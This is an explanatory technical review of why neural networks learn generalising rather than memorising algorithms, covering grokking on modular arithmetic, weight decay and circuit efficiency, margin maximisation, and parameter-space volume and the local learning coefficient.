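# Weight decay, circuit efficiency and basin volume as explanations of which algorithm a neural network learns

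## Grokking and the question of which algorithm training selects

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A vast number of settings usually match the examples equally well, but they can produce their outputs in different ways. One network may store an answer for each example, while another follows a general procedure that also works on inputs outside the training set. Researchers have offered two general explanations of which kind of solution training finds. One is based on the size of the weights, which a common technique called weight decay keeps small. The other is based on volume, which is how much of the space of possible weight settings a solution takes up. Most of the evidence comes from small networks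 that learn arithmetic, and especially from grokking, in which a network memorises its examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later.

### Loss, logits and weight decay

The networks in these experiments choose one answer from a fixed list. The network computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and the training loss is its average over the training examples. Gradient descent, the basic training method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it.

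A network that already ranks the correct answer first on every training example can still lower this loss by scaling up all its logits, which moves the probability of the correct answer closer to 1. The easy way to get larger logits is to make the weights larger. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. The usual measure of the weights' overall size is the parameter norm, ||w||, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of (α/2)||w||² to the loss, where α sets the strength. The gradient of that penalty is αw, so a step against it removes a small fraction of each weight.

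The equivalence does not hold for AdamW, the optimiser used in the best-known grokking experiments. AdamW is a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, created AdamW by taking the shrinking step out of this division, so that every weight decays at the same rate. They also proved that no penalty strength reproduces this kind of decay in an optimiser that scales the steps of different weights by different amounts.

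Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, gave a partial answer to what, if anything, AdamW minimises. They showed that if full-batch training with AdamW converges, then under mild conditions it converges to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the plain loss with every weight at most 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the decay strength. This constraint limits the largest weight, so a network can satisfy it with a large or a small Euclidean norm. The claim that weight decay selects the smallest norm therefore fits plain gradient descent but is only an approximation for most grokking experiments, which use AdamW.

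### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and answered nearly all of those examples correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

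The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. The wait grew quickly as the training set shrank. For a table of rearrangements of five objects, with around 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. For one polynomial, the networks memorised the training data but never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

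Weight decay improved generalisation more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. But they ran the famous division experiment without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can come. That result is hard to reconcile with an explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay alone.

Much of the later work uses addition modulo 113, which adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. This gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, about 3,830, using AdamW with a decay strength of 1, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs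 (passes through the training set) and then climbed to nearly 100%.

### A stored table and a trigonometric algorithm

The crudest way to fit 3,830 sums is to memorise them. A network that does this raises the logit of the right answer for each training pair separately, and its output for any other pair is arbitrary. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler task, designed to make memorisation easier to see. A network received strings of thirty 1s and 0s and had to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. While it was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty digits, including the 27 irrelevant ones, which help to tell one training string from another. By the time it generalised, the weights on those 27 had shrunk almost to zero.

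For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network does after it has grokked. It places the numbers on a circle and adds angles, in three steps:

1. The network turns each input number a into the angle 2πka/113, for a whole number k called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two inputs using the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle.
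3. For each candidate answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle of c. That cosine is the candidate's logit, up to a scale factor, and it is largest when c is the correct answer.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary clock face to illustrate this algorithm. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so in the sum 10 + 3 modulo 12, ten becomes 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866) and three becomes 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees. The logit is cos 0° = 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.866 for 12 and 2 o'clock, and −1 for 7 o'clock, on the opposite side of the clock. The answer is 1 because 1 o'clock has the highest logit.

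The circle has 113 positions, so adjacent ones are close together. At any single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-best answer scores 0.998. The network widens this small margin by adding up the results from several frequencies. The waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

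The evidence that the network computes this way is unusually good. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also found ten directions in the activity of the hidden neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that carry the calculation. Without them, the network did worse than random guessing.

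### Growth before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to define two measures of its development during training. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it shows how well the trigonometric algorithm would perform alone. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that relies on a stored table, because the table's effect is spread over all frequencies, but a network that relies on the trigonometric algorithm should perform badly.

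For the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected if the network was only memorising. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 training and test loss both stayed flat, but the excluded loss was rising and the restricted loss had begun to fall. The network was already switching to the trigonometric algorithm on its training examples. Test performance improved only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the remains of the stored table disappeared. The improvement was probably delayed because a partly removed table still adds large, arbitrary logits on pairs it never stored, and these outweigh the correct ones.

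The sum of squared weights fell during the long flat stretch and dropped sharply in the final stretch, so Nanda and colleagues credit weight decay with driving the change. The timing is only suggestive. They also found that their networks failed to grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, which seems to conflict with Power and colleagues' division run.

Both measures require knowing the finished algorithm in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes this as the usual way to build a progress measure and grokking as the case where the approach has been most fully demonstrated. Gradual growth also appears with other measures and another training method. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with an optimiser whose steps have a fixed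 length. Over a stretch of training they had chosen beforehand, the training loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a fresh output layer to the existing hidden neurons at each point, using only the training examples. This refitted version reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself, so the useful features were in place before the network's own output layer used them well.

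### Two explanations for one choice

The training examples don't favour the trigonometric algorithm, since the stored table also gets all 3,830 of them right. The training set is also compatible with any answers on the remaining 8,900 or so pairs. The number of ways to fill in those answers has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of them matches addition. Something else about the network or its training must explain why networks so often learn addition.

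On the norm account, training selects the algorithm that uses weights most efficiently. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the same network, one that memorises and one that generalises. The loss rewards large logits and weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours the circuit that produces larger logits from the same parameter norm. The memorising circuit, a stored table, needs more weight for every example added to it, while the generalising trigonometric circuit needs no change because it already gives the right answer for the new example. With enough data, the trigonometric circuit therefore needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits. The network memorises first only because the table is quicker to learn, and further training then shifts weight from the table to the algorithm.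 *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which memorisation is followed by two stages where weight decay prunes the network down to a few frequencies.

The volume account compares how much of the space of possible weight settings each solution occupies. Solutions that still work when the weights vary a great deal fill a large region, while those that need many weights to take nearly exact values fill a small one. If training lands in low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their size, it will usually end in a large one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, attribute the outcome mainly to the architecture, which gives simple functions more volume, and hold that the optimiser need do little more than lower the loss without strongly favouring some solutions over others. However,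 Pearce and colleagues point out that there can be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it, so the region for the general solution has to be larger than a huge number of small ones combined. Experiments have not settled whether it is. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe two recent tests with opposite results and suggest that the size of the training set explains the difference.

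To predict a network's internal mechanism from how it was trained, we need to know whether the norm account or the volume account is right, or how far each is. Under the norm account, the factors to examine are weight decay and the amount of data. Under the volume account, they are the architecture and the starting distribution of the weights. The question also matters for AI safety. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that tests cannot by themselves establish that a widely used AI system is safe, because two networks with equal training performance may compute their answers differently and then behave differently on new inputs. Most current methods for making such systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data, which affects the mechanism only indirectly.

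It is less clear how specific a prediction to ask for. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can produce a different generalising algorithm on the same training set. Their "Pizza" networks average the two points on the circle, while the "Clock" networks add the angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer by combining several approximate remainders. Even the same algorithm can use very different amounts of a network. When Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, evened out the size of the training signal across neurons, the effective number of neurons in a layer of 256 rose from about 154 to 254. The algorithm was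 the same, and the training loss and parameter norm stayed within a few percent, so comparing total norms would barely distinguish the two networks.

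## How weight decay favours the circuit that needs less norm

On the norm account, training keeps changing a network that already gets every training example right, because larger logits still lower its cross-entropy loss. But each equal increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. With 113 possible answers and every wrong logit at 0, raising the correct logit from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.56 to 0.005, and raising it from 10 to 15 can cut the loss by at most another 0.005.

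The weight decay penalty rises faster and faster as the weights grow. The weights stop growing when a further increase would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the loss. Stronger weight decay should make them stop at a smaller norm. Measurements in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) fit this. Networks grokked at a norm of about 63 with a decay strength of 0.3, 55 with a strength of 1 and 49 with a strength of 3. At strength 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1%.

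Varma and colleagues apply the same balance to two circuits inside one network. Both circuits answer every training example correctly, and the network's logits are the sum of theirs. Weakening one circuit and strengthening the other by the same amount leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, but it changes the penalty if one circuit is more efficient. Training can therefore keep lowering the sum of loss and penalty long after training accuracy reaches 100%, by shifting strength to the more efficient circuit. This sum doesn't depend on the test examples, so test accuracy improves only if the more efficient circuit is also the one that generalises.

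### Three ingredients and a simulation

On this theory, grokking needs three ingredients:

1. The task has both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and both do well on the training examples.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn, so the memorising circuit dominates early on.

Varma and colleagues checked that these are enough with a simulation far simpler than a real network. Each "circuit" is a fixed table of outputs for a task with 113 possible answers. The generalising table gives a logit of 1 to the right answer on every input. The memorising table does the same on training inputs, but on test inputs it gives the logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Gradient descent adjusts only each table's strength, the number that multiplies its logits. On a test input, the right answer gets the highest logit when the generalising table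 is stronger.

To control the speed of learning, they made each strength the product of two trained factors. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other, so a product that starts with two small factors grows slowly at first and then accelerates. One factor started at 0 in both circuits. The other started at 1 in the memorising circuit and at 0.005 in the generalising one. At equal strength, the memorising circuit had a norm of 2 and the generalising circuit had a norm of 1.

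With these settings, the simulation grokked. The memorising circuit grew first. The generalising circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising circuit while the total norm fell. When the generalising circuit's norm was raised from 1 to 4, which made it the less efficient one, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When its efficiency was restored but both circuits had the same starting values, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

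The simulation assumes the three ingredients, so it can't show that real networks have them. The falling norm, at least, appears in real training runs. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 tracked runs had a real delay between memorising and generalising, and in all 14 the norm was lower at the end of the delay than at the start. The norm at the start did not predict the length of the delay, but runs whose norm shrank faster grokked sooner.

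The theory does not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Varma offered a tentative reason. Memorising one example lowers the loss whether or not the network has memorised any others, so a memorising circuit can develop one example at a time. The parts of a generalising circuit are useful only in combination, so the gradient does little to strengthen each part until the others have formed.

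Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of speed in real transformers by timing generalisation and memorisation separately. To time generalisation, they trained networks of many sizes on half of a modular division table and recorded when each reached 99% accuracy on the other half. To time memorisation, they trained the same networks on random answers containing the same amount of information. Small networks generalised faster than they memorised and showed no delay on the division task, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training set. As the networks grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation, and consistent grokking began near the size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation.

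The match was not exact, since grokking began at a size consistently offset from the crossing. The generalisation time is also an imperfect measure, because it may include some memorising. But the fitted curves gave a testable prediction that no size of network would grok consistently for moduli above roughly 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested grokked consistently.

### How the best solution divides strength between circuits

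It isn't obvious whether weight decay should remove the less efficient circuit altogether or only weaken it. The answer depends on how quickly a circuit's norm has to grow as its strength increases. Varma and colleagues take their model of this from a simple network with κ layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If the network has no added constants, multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its outputs by c^κ. A circuit with norm P at strength 1 therefore needs a norm of s^(1/κ)P to reach strength s. With two circuits, the quantity that training minimises becomes

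cross-entropy(s₁ + s₂) + (α/2)(s₁^(2/κ)P₁² + s₂^(2/κ)P₂²).

The theorem assumes that the circuits give identical logits on the training examples, so the cross-entropy depends only on their total strength. The best way to divide that total among the circuits is the one with the smallest weight decay penalty.

If κ is below 2, the power 2/κ is above 1, so each extra unit of strength in a circuit costs more than the one before. It then pays to use both circuits, up to the point where a little more strength would cost the same in either. Setting those two costs equal means that s^((2−κ)/κ)P² has the same value for both circuits, which gives

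s ∝ P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The simulation used κ = 1.2, so the exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3. The generalising circuit, with P = 1, gets a share of 1, and the memorising circuit, with P = 2, gets a share of 2^(−3) = 1/8, which makes the split 8 to 1.

For a total strength of 9, the squared norm is smallest when the generalising circuit has strength 8 and the memorising circuit has strength 1, which gives 8^(5/3) × 1 + 1 × 4 = 36. The squared norm is 38.9 if the generalising circuit has all the strength, 61.3 if the two circuits split it evenly, and 155.8 if the memorising circuit has it all.

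At κ = 2, each extra unit of strength in a circuit adds the same amount of squared norm, and above 2 each unit adds less than the one before. In both cases, the best solution gives all the strength to the most efficient circuit. With κ = 3 and the same total strength of 9, the 8 to 1 split has a squared norm of 8, while the generalising circuit alone has 4.3. Below 2, the best ratio of strengths rises quickly as κ approaches 2. For norms of 1 and 2, it is 4 to 1 at κ = 1, 64 to 1 at κ = 1.5 and more than 260,000 to 1 at κ = 1.8.

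The theorem identifies the lowest point of the objective, but training may not reach it. When κ is above 2, the first small amount of strength in an unused circuit adds more to the weight decay penalty than any later increase of the same size. In this model, a network that relies entirely on memorisation is then at a local minimum, where every small change raises the objective, even if the generalising circuit would need far less norm at full strength. The generalising circuit would need to have some strength already, either from the random initial weights or from an earlier stage of training.

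### Why more data favours the generalising circuit

So far, we have only assumed that the generalising circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derive this from the number of training examples, by comparing the network that training with weight decay finds for D examples with the one it finds when one more example is added. The second network should not be more efficient, because then it would also have been the better solution for the original D examples. It can be equally efficient if the first network already gets the new example right, since nothing needs to change, but if the first network gets it wrong, the loss on that example is high and correcting it takes extra norm, which makes the second network less efficient.

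The trigonometric circuit therefore needs no extra norm to fit more examples, whereas a stored table needs more for nearly every added example, because it gets an unseen sum right only about once in 113 tries. For a handful of examples, the table should still need less norm than the trigonometric circuit. As the training set grows, the norm the table needs rises towards the fixed norm the trigonometric circuit needs, and the critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two are equal.

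Suppose each memorised example takes 1 unit of squared norm and the whole generalising circuit takes 1,500 units to produce the same logits. Memorising 1,000 examples then takes less squared norm than generalising, while memorising 2,000 takes more, and the critical dataset size is 1,500. The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies both squared norms equally, so it does not affect which is smaller. The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay makes a network grok sooner without changing the amount of data it needs, and Varma and colleagues found support for this in later tests.

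Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, but this does not necessarily contradict the prediction. They mainly compared weight decay with other training methods, whereas the prediction concerns different strengths of weight decay. They also stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so a network that needed more time would have looked like one that needed more data.

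A more serious problem is that α does not drop out completely. Changing α also changes how large the logits are when training settles. If memorising uses fewer layers than generalising, its norm has to rise faster as the logits grow, so the critical dataset size shifts with α. This cannot happen in the model, because it assumes the same κ for both circuits. Measuring how much the critical dataset size changes with α in practice therefore partly tests that assumption.

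For some tasks, the critical dataset size may be larger than the full table of examples. If the table is small, memorising all of it can still take less norm than computing the answers. This is one possible reason why Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on one polynomial, even with 95% of its table, although slow learning would produce the same result. A task also has no single critical size, because networks that start from different random weights learn circuits of noticeably different efficiency, perhaps by using different frequencies. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept".

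### Shared weights, unequal logits and the value of κ

The penalty formula assumes that each circuit has its own weights. Varma told Filan that this is "completely unrealistic", though he thinks the simplified model still predicts well. When a network goes from memorising to generalising, much of its norm stays in the same weights, far more than would by chance. He suspects that some weights start out large and that both circuits learn to use them. When circuits share weights, their squared norms don't add up to the network's total. If two circuits both need a certain weight to be large, the penalty counts it only once, but if they need it to have different values, they interfere with each other.

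Real circuits can also become stronger without multiplying all their weights by the same number. Varma pointed out that a network with spare capacity can copy a circuit instead, and said that copying adds less norm, which is true only if κ is below 2. At κ = 1.2, doubling a circuit's strength by scaling multiplies its squared norm by 3.2, while adding a second copy multiplies it by 2. At κ = 3, scaling multiplies it by only 1.6, less than copying does. In either case, the circuit's internal layout can change as it grows, so its P may not stay constant, which the theorem requires.

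The assumption of identical training logits also fails in practice, because generalising circuits are more confident on some examples than on others. The least confident examples contribute most of the cross-entropy, and memorising a few of them may take less norm than strengthening the whole generalising circuit. A network could then keep some memorisation at any value of κ, even where the theorem rules out mixtures.

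The architecture of the networks in these experiments suggests a larger κ than their behaviour does. In a one-layer transformer, information about the two numbers passes through about six weight matrices on its way to the logits: the embedding, two in the attention layer, two in the hidden layer and the output matrix. Doubling all six would multiply the logits by about 64 if the attention pattern stayed the same, which suggests a κ of around 6. At that value, the theorem allows only one circuit to survive. But Varma and colleagues trained some networks near the critical dataset size that settled at middling test accuracy, as a mixture of circuits would. Varma also told Filan that networks keep a small gap between training and test performance even with plenty of data, which the theorem predicts for a small κ.

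Shared weights could explain the discrepancy. If the two circuits share most of their matrices, the network might shift the balance between them by adjusting a single matrix. The logits would then grow in proportion to that matrix, as if κ were 1. But then the number of layers does not determine κ, so the theorem can't give the ratio for a real network in advance. Its more general prediction that a more efficient circuit ends up stronger depends much less on these details.

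### Efficiency as margin, with and without weight decay

Efficiency is closely related to the margin, an older concept. The margin on a single example is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any training example. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its outputs by c^L, so L plays the role of κ. Scaling up the weights of such a network enlarges its margin without changing its answers. For a fair comparison, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) divides the margin by ||w||^L to get the normalised margin, γ.

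A network with a margin of exactly 1 satisfies γ||w||^L = 1, so its norm is γ^(−1/L). The network with the largest normalised margin therefore achieves a given margin with the smallest norm. If two circuits give identical logits on the training examples, as the theorem assumes, the one with the smaller P has the larger normalised margin. With L = 2, halving P quadruples the normalised margin.

Measuring efficiency by the correct logit gives different results from measuring it by the margin when circuits spread their logits differently. In a trigonometric circuit with only one frequency, the correct logit is barely higher than the next highest, so the circuit looks much more efficient than it is if only the correct logit is measured. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the loss depends on the gap between logits, but they measured the correct logit because they had no clearly better measure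 for a task with many possible answers.

*Regularization Matters* (2018) proves that, in homogeneous networks, the normalised margin at the global minimum of the regularised loss approaches its largest possible value as the strength of weight decay goes to zero. The training loss behaves roughly like exp(−γ||w||^L), where γ is the normalised margin, ||w|| is the weight norm and L is the network's degree of homogeneity, so a larger γ gives a lower loss at any given norm. Training may not find the global minimum.

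In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition in a network with one wide hidden layer whose units square their inputs, trained on the full addition table. They proved that in every solution with the largest margin, each active neuron's input and output weights are cosine waves of a single frequency. The trigonometric algorithm is built from such waves, so it has a larger margin than any other way of fitting the full table, including storing it. The theorem does not cover training on part of the table, so it gives no critical dataset size.

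The match with trained transformers is only partial. The solution with the largest margin uses all 56 available frequencies for addition modulo 113, while the main transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. Morwani and colleagues also replaced the Euclidean norm with one based on the cubes of the neurons' norms. Each neuron's output grows as the cube of its weights, so the network can divide the output among equally good neurons without increasing this norm. This is the boundary case of Varma and colleagues' theorem, where κ equals the power in the penalty. Ordinary weight decay uses squares, so in this network the penalty is smaller when fewer neurons produce the output. That may be one reason trained networks use fewer frequencies.

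Varma and colleagues say the biggest gap in their theory is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. In some runs described in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), the norm rose throughout training. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly, adding to the effect of weight decay. Lyu and Li proved that plain gradient descent has such a bias on homogeneous networks. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, even though the norm grows without limit. Grokking with a rising norm therefore disproves the claim that grokking requires the norm to fall, but the network may still be becoming more efficient.

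This effect is slow because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. With a constant learning rate, the norm eventually grows only as the Lth root of the logarithm of training time. Ignoring constants, a two-layer network whose norm reached some value after a thousand steps would need a trillion steps in total to double it. When Lyu and Li trained classifiers on handwritten digits, the normalised margin rose slowly over 10,000 epochs, and it grew much faster when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) also treats this growth in margin as a possible cause of late generalisation, though the transition may be less sharp than under weight decay.

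An increasing margin does not guarantee that a network will switch circuits. Lyu and Li proved only that the proportions among the weights approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin. A deep network can have many such points, and some may have margins far below the largest. If one of these points is a memorising solution, gradient descent could settle there and the network would never generalise. Their proof also does not cover AdamW.

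## How volume in parameter space could select a solution

In the volume account, the architecture determines how much of weight space each function fills, and the optimiser determines how much that volume affects which function the network learns. The account does not require training to penalise large weights.

### Many weight settings for one function

One way to describe a network's behaviour is to list its answer to every possible input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) treat each such list as a function. Their parameter-function map assigns a function to every weight setting. Many settings give the same function, but some functions come from far more settings than others.

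Even a single neuron has this imbalance. Suppose its input x is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input and flip the input. If w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, each constant function has a probability of 3/8, while copying and flipping have 1/8 each. The constant functions are more likely because b affects the output for both inputs, so the two outputs tend to match.

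Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the imbalance in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common had a probability of about 1%. If the formula holds for every function, the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common, but this is an extrapolation because ten billion samples cover only the top ten or so orders. The relationship between rank and probability barely changed when they drew the weights from a different distribution.

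The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten their lists of answers a great deal. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, K(f) is an estimate of the length in bits of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound is only a ceiling. It makes complex functions rare, but a simple function can be rare too. Nor does it prove that a given architecture is biased, only that any bias must take this form.

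### A few simple functions against many complex ones

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, compared two opposing effects. Each simple function occupies a larger region of parameter space, but there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights produce functions of each complexity about equally often. If the bias towards simplicity is slightly weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions as a group become about a thousand times more likely with each extra 100 bits of complexity.

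Each answer in addition modulo 113 contains log₂113, or about 6.8, bits of information, so the 3,830 training answers contain about 26,000 bits. A complex function picked at random matches them all with a probability of around 2^(−26,000), which is also roughly the combined probability of all the memorising functions. In the ideal case, addition therefore outweighs them if its own complexity is below about 26,000 bits. A very short computer program can add modulo 113, but the relevant complexity is the one reflected in the network's own parameter-function map. Mingard and colleagues measured the 2^(−K) pattern on functions of seven binary inputs, not on modular addition.

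Mingard and colleagues also tested whether weakening the bias harms generalisation. In a ten-layer network with tanh units, random weights produce more complex functions as their spread, σ, increases. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ possible ways to label the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ = 1 generalised much better than networks with σ = 8. Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. On very complex targets, both generalised badly.

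The distribution of functions under random weights also predicted the main trends in how complex trained networks' functions would be. This is good evidence that the starting distribution matters, but it does not separate the effect of volume from that of weight norm, because weights with eight times the spread also start training with eight times the norm.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

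*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis to explain generalisation without assuming any special bias in gradient descent. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill more volume than those that generalise badly, so almost any method of reaching low loss will tend to find one that generalises well. The paper's evidence included networks found by guessing weights at random until a guess fitted a very small training set.

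The hypothesis does not hold for every architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model fits data with a product of several matrices. It proves that the hypothesis fails when the model is wide enough relative to its depth, but holds when the model is deep enough relative to its width.

Researchers also disagree about which volumes to compare. Pakman and colleagues take all the weight settings that give no training errors and ask what fraction of their total volume has low test error. Others compare the sizes of individual low-loss basins. In a network with N weights, a basin that is twice as wide in every direction has 2^N times the volume. However, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small basins can together have more volume than a large one. Comparing one memorising basin with one generalising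 basin therefore doesn't show which kind of solution takes up more volume overall.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from weaker ones. In the strong version, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density at a setting w is then proportional to

ρ(w) exp(−nL(w)),

where ρ is the prior, usually the distribution of the starting weights, L is the average training loss and n is the number of training examples. At equal loss, one solution can be likelier than another only by taking up more of the prior.

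Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with a particular kind of added noise, would satisfy it, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also fails to match the posterior distribution inside a single basin. In a basin with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, the posterior is twice as wide in the shallower direction. Gradient descent without noise multiplies the distance from the minimum by exp(−ht) in a direction of curvature h, where t is the training time. Runs that start equally spread in both directions are therefore about 20 times as spread out in the shallower direction at t = 1, and about 400 times at t = 2.

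Their basin version assumes only that the probability of ending in a low-loss basin is proportional to that basin's share of the prior. The distribution inside a basin can take any form.

They also endorse a looser version that lets training favour some regions over others. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B].

The volume of a region is its probability under the starting distribution, and the density is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability there. Before training, that factor is 1, so its logarithm, the density term, is zero. Under the strong version, the density term would stay at zero for regions of equal loss, while the looser version requires only that the volume term stay larger than the density term. Suppose the generalising region is a million times larger, but training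 multiplies the probability of the memorising region by a factor a thousand times greater. The generalising solution is then still a thousand times more likely.

### How quickly a basin shrinks

The volume of a basin depends on how much loss we allow. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most ε above the loss at the minimum.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε. The loss w₁² doesn't depend on w₂, so if both weights range from −1 to 1, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, and V(ε) = 4√ε. The exponent of ε, written λ, is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10.

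*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) introduced this exponent as a measure of a trained network's complexity. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the local learning coefficient (LLC), so a minimum that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower value because some changes to their weights don't affect the function they compute. In a network whose hidden units square their inputs, for example, doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function the same. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derived a formula for λ in such networks. In the typical case, if the network is not too wide, λ is d/2 minus 1/2 for each hidden unit.

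The LLC also accounts for directions that are only partly flat. In one dimension, the loss w⁴ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The curvature at its minimum is zero, as it would be if the weight had no effect, so a measure based on curvature cannot distinguish the two cases. A smooth change of coordinates can alter curvature and volume, but not λ.

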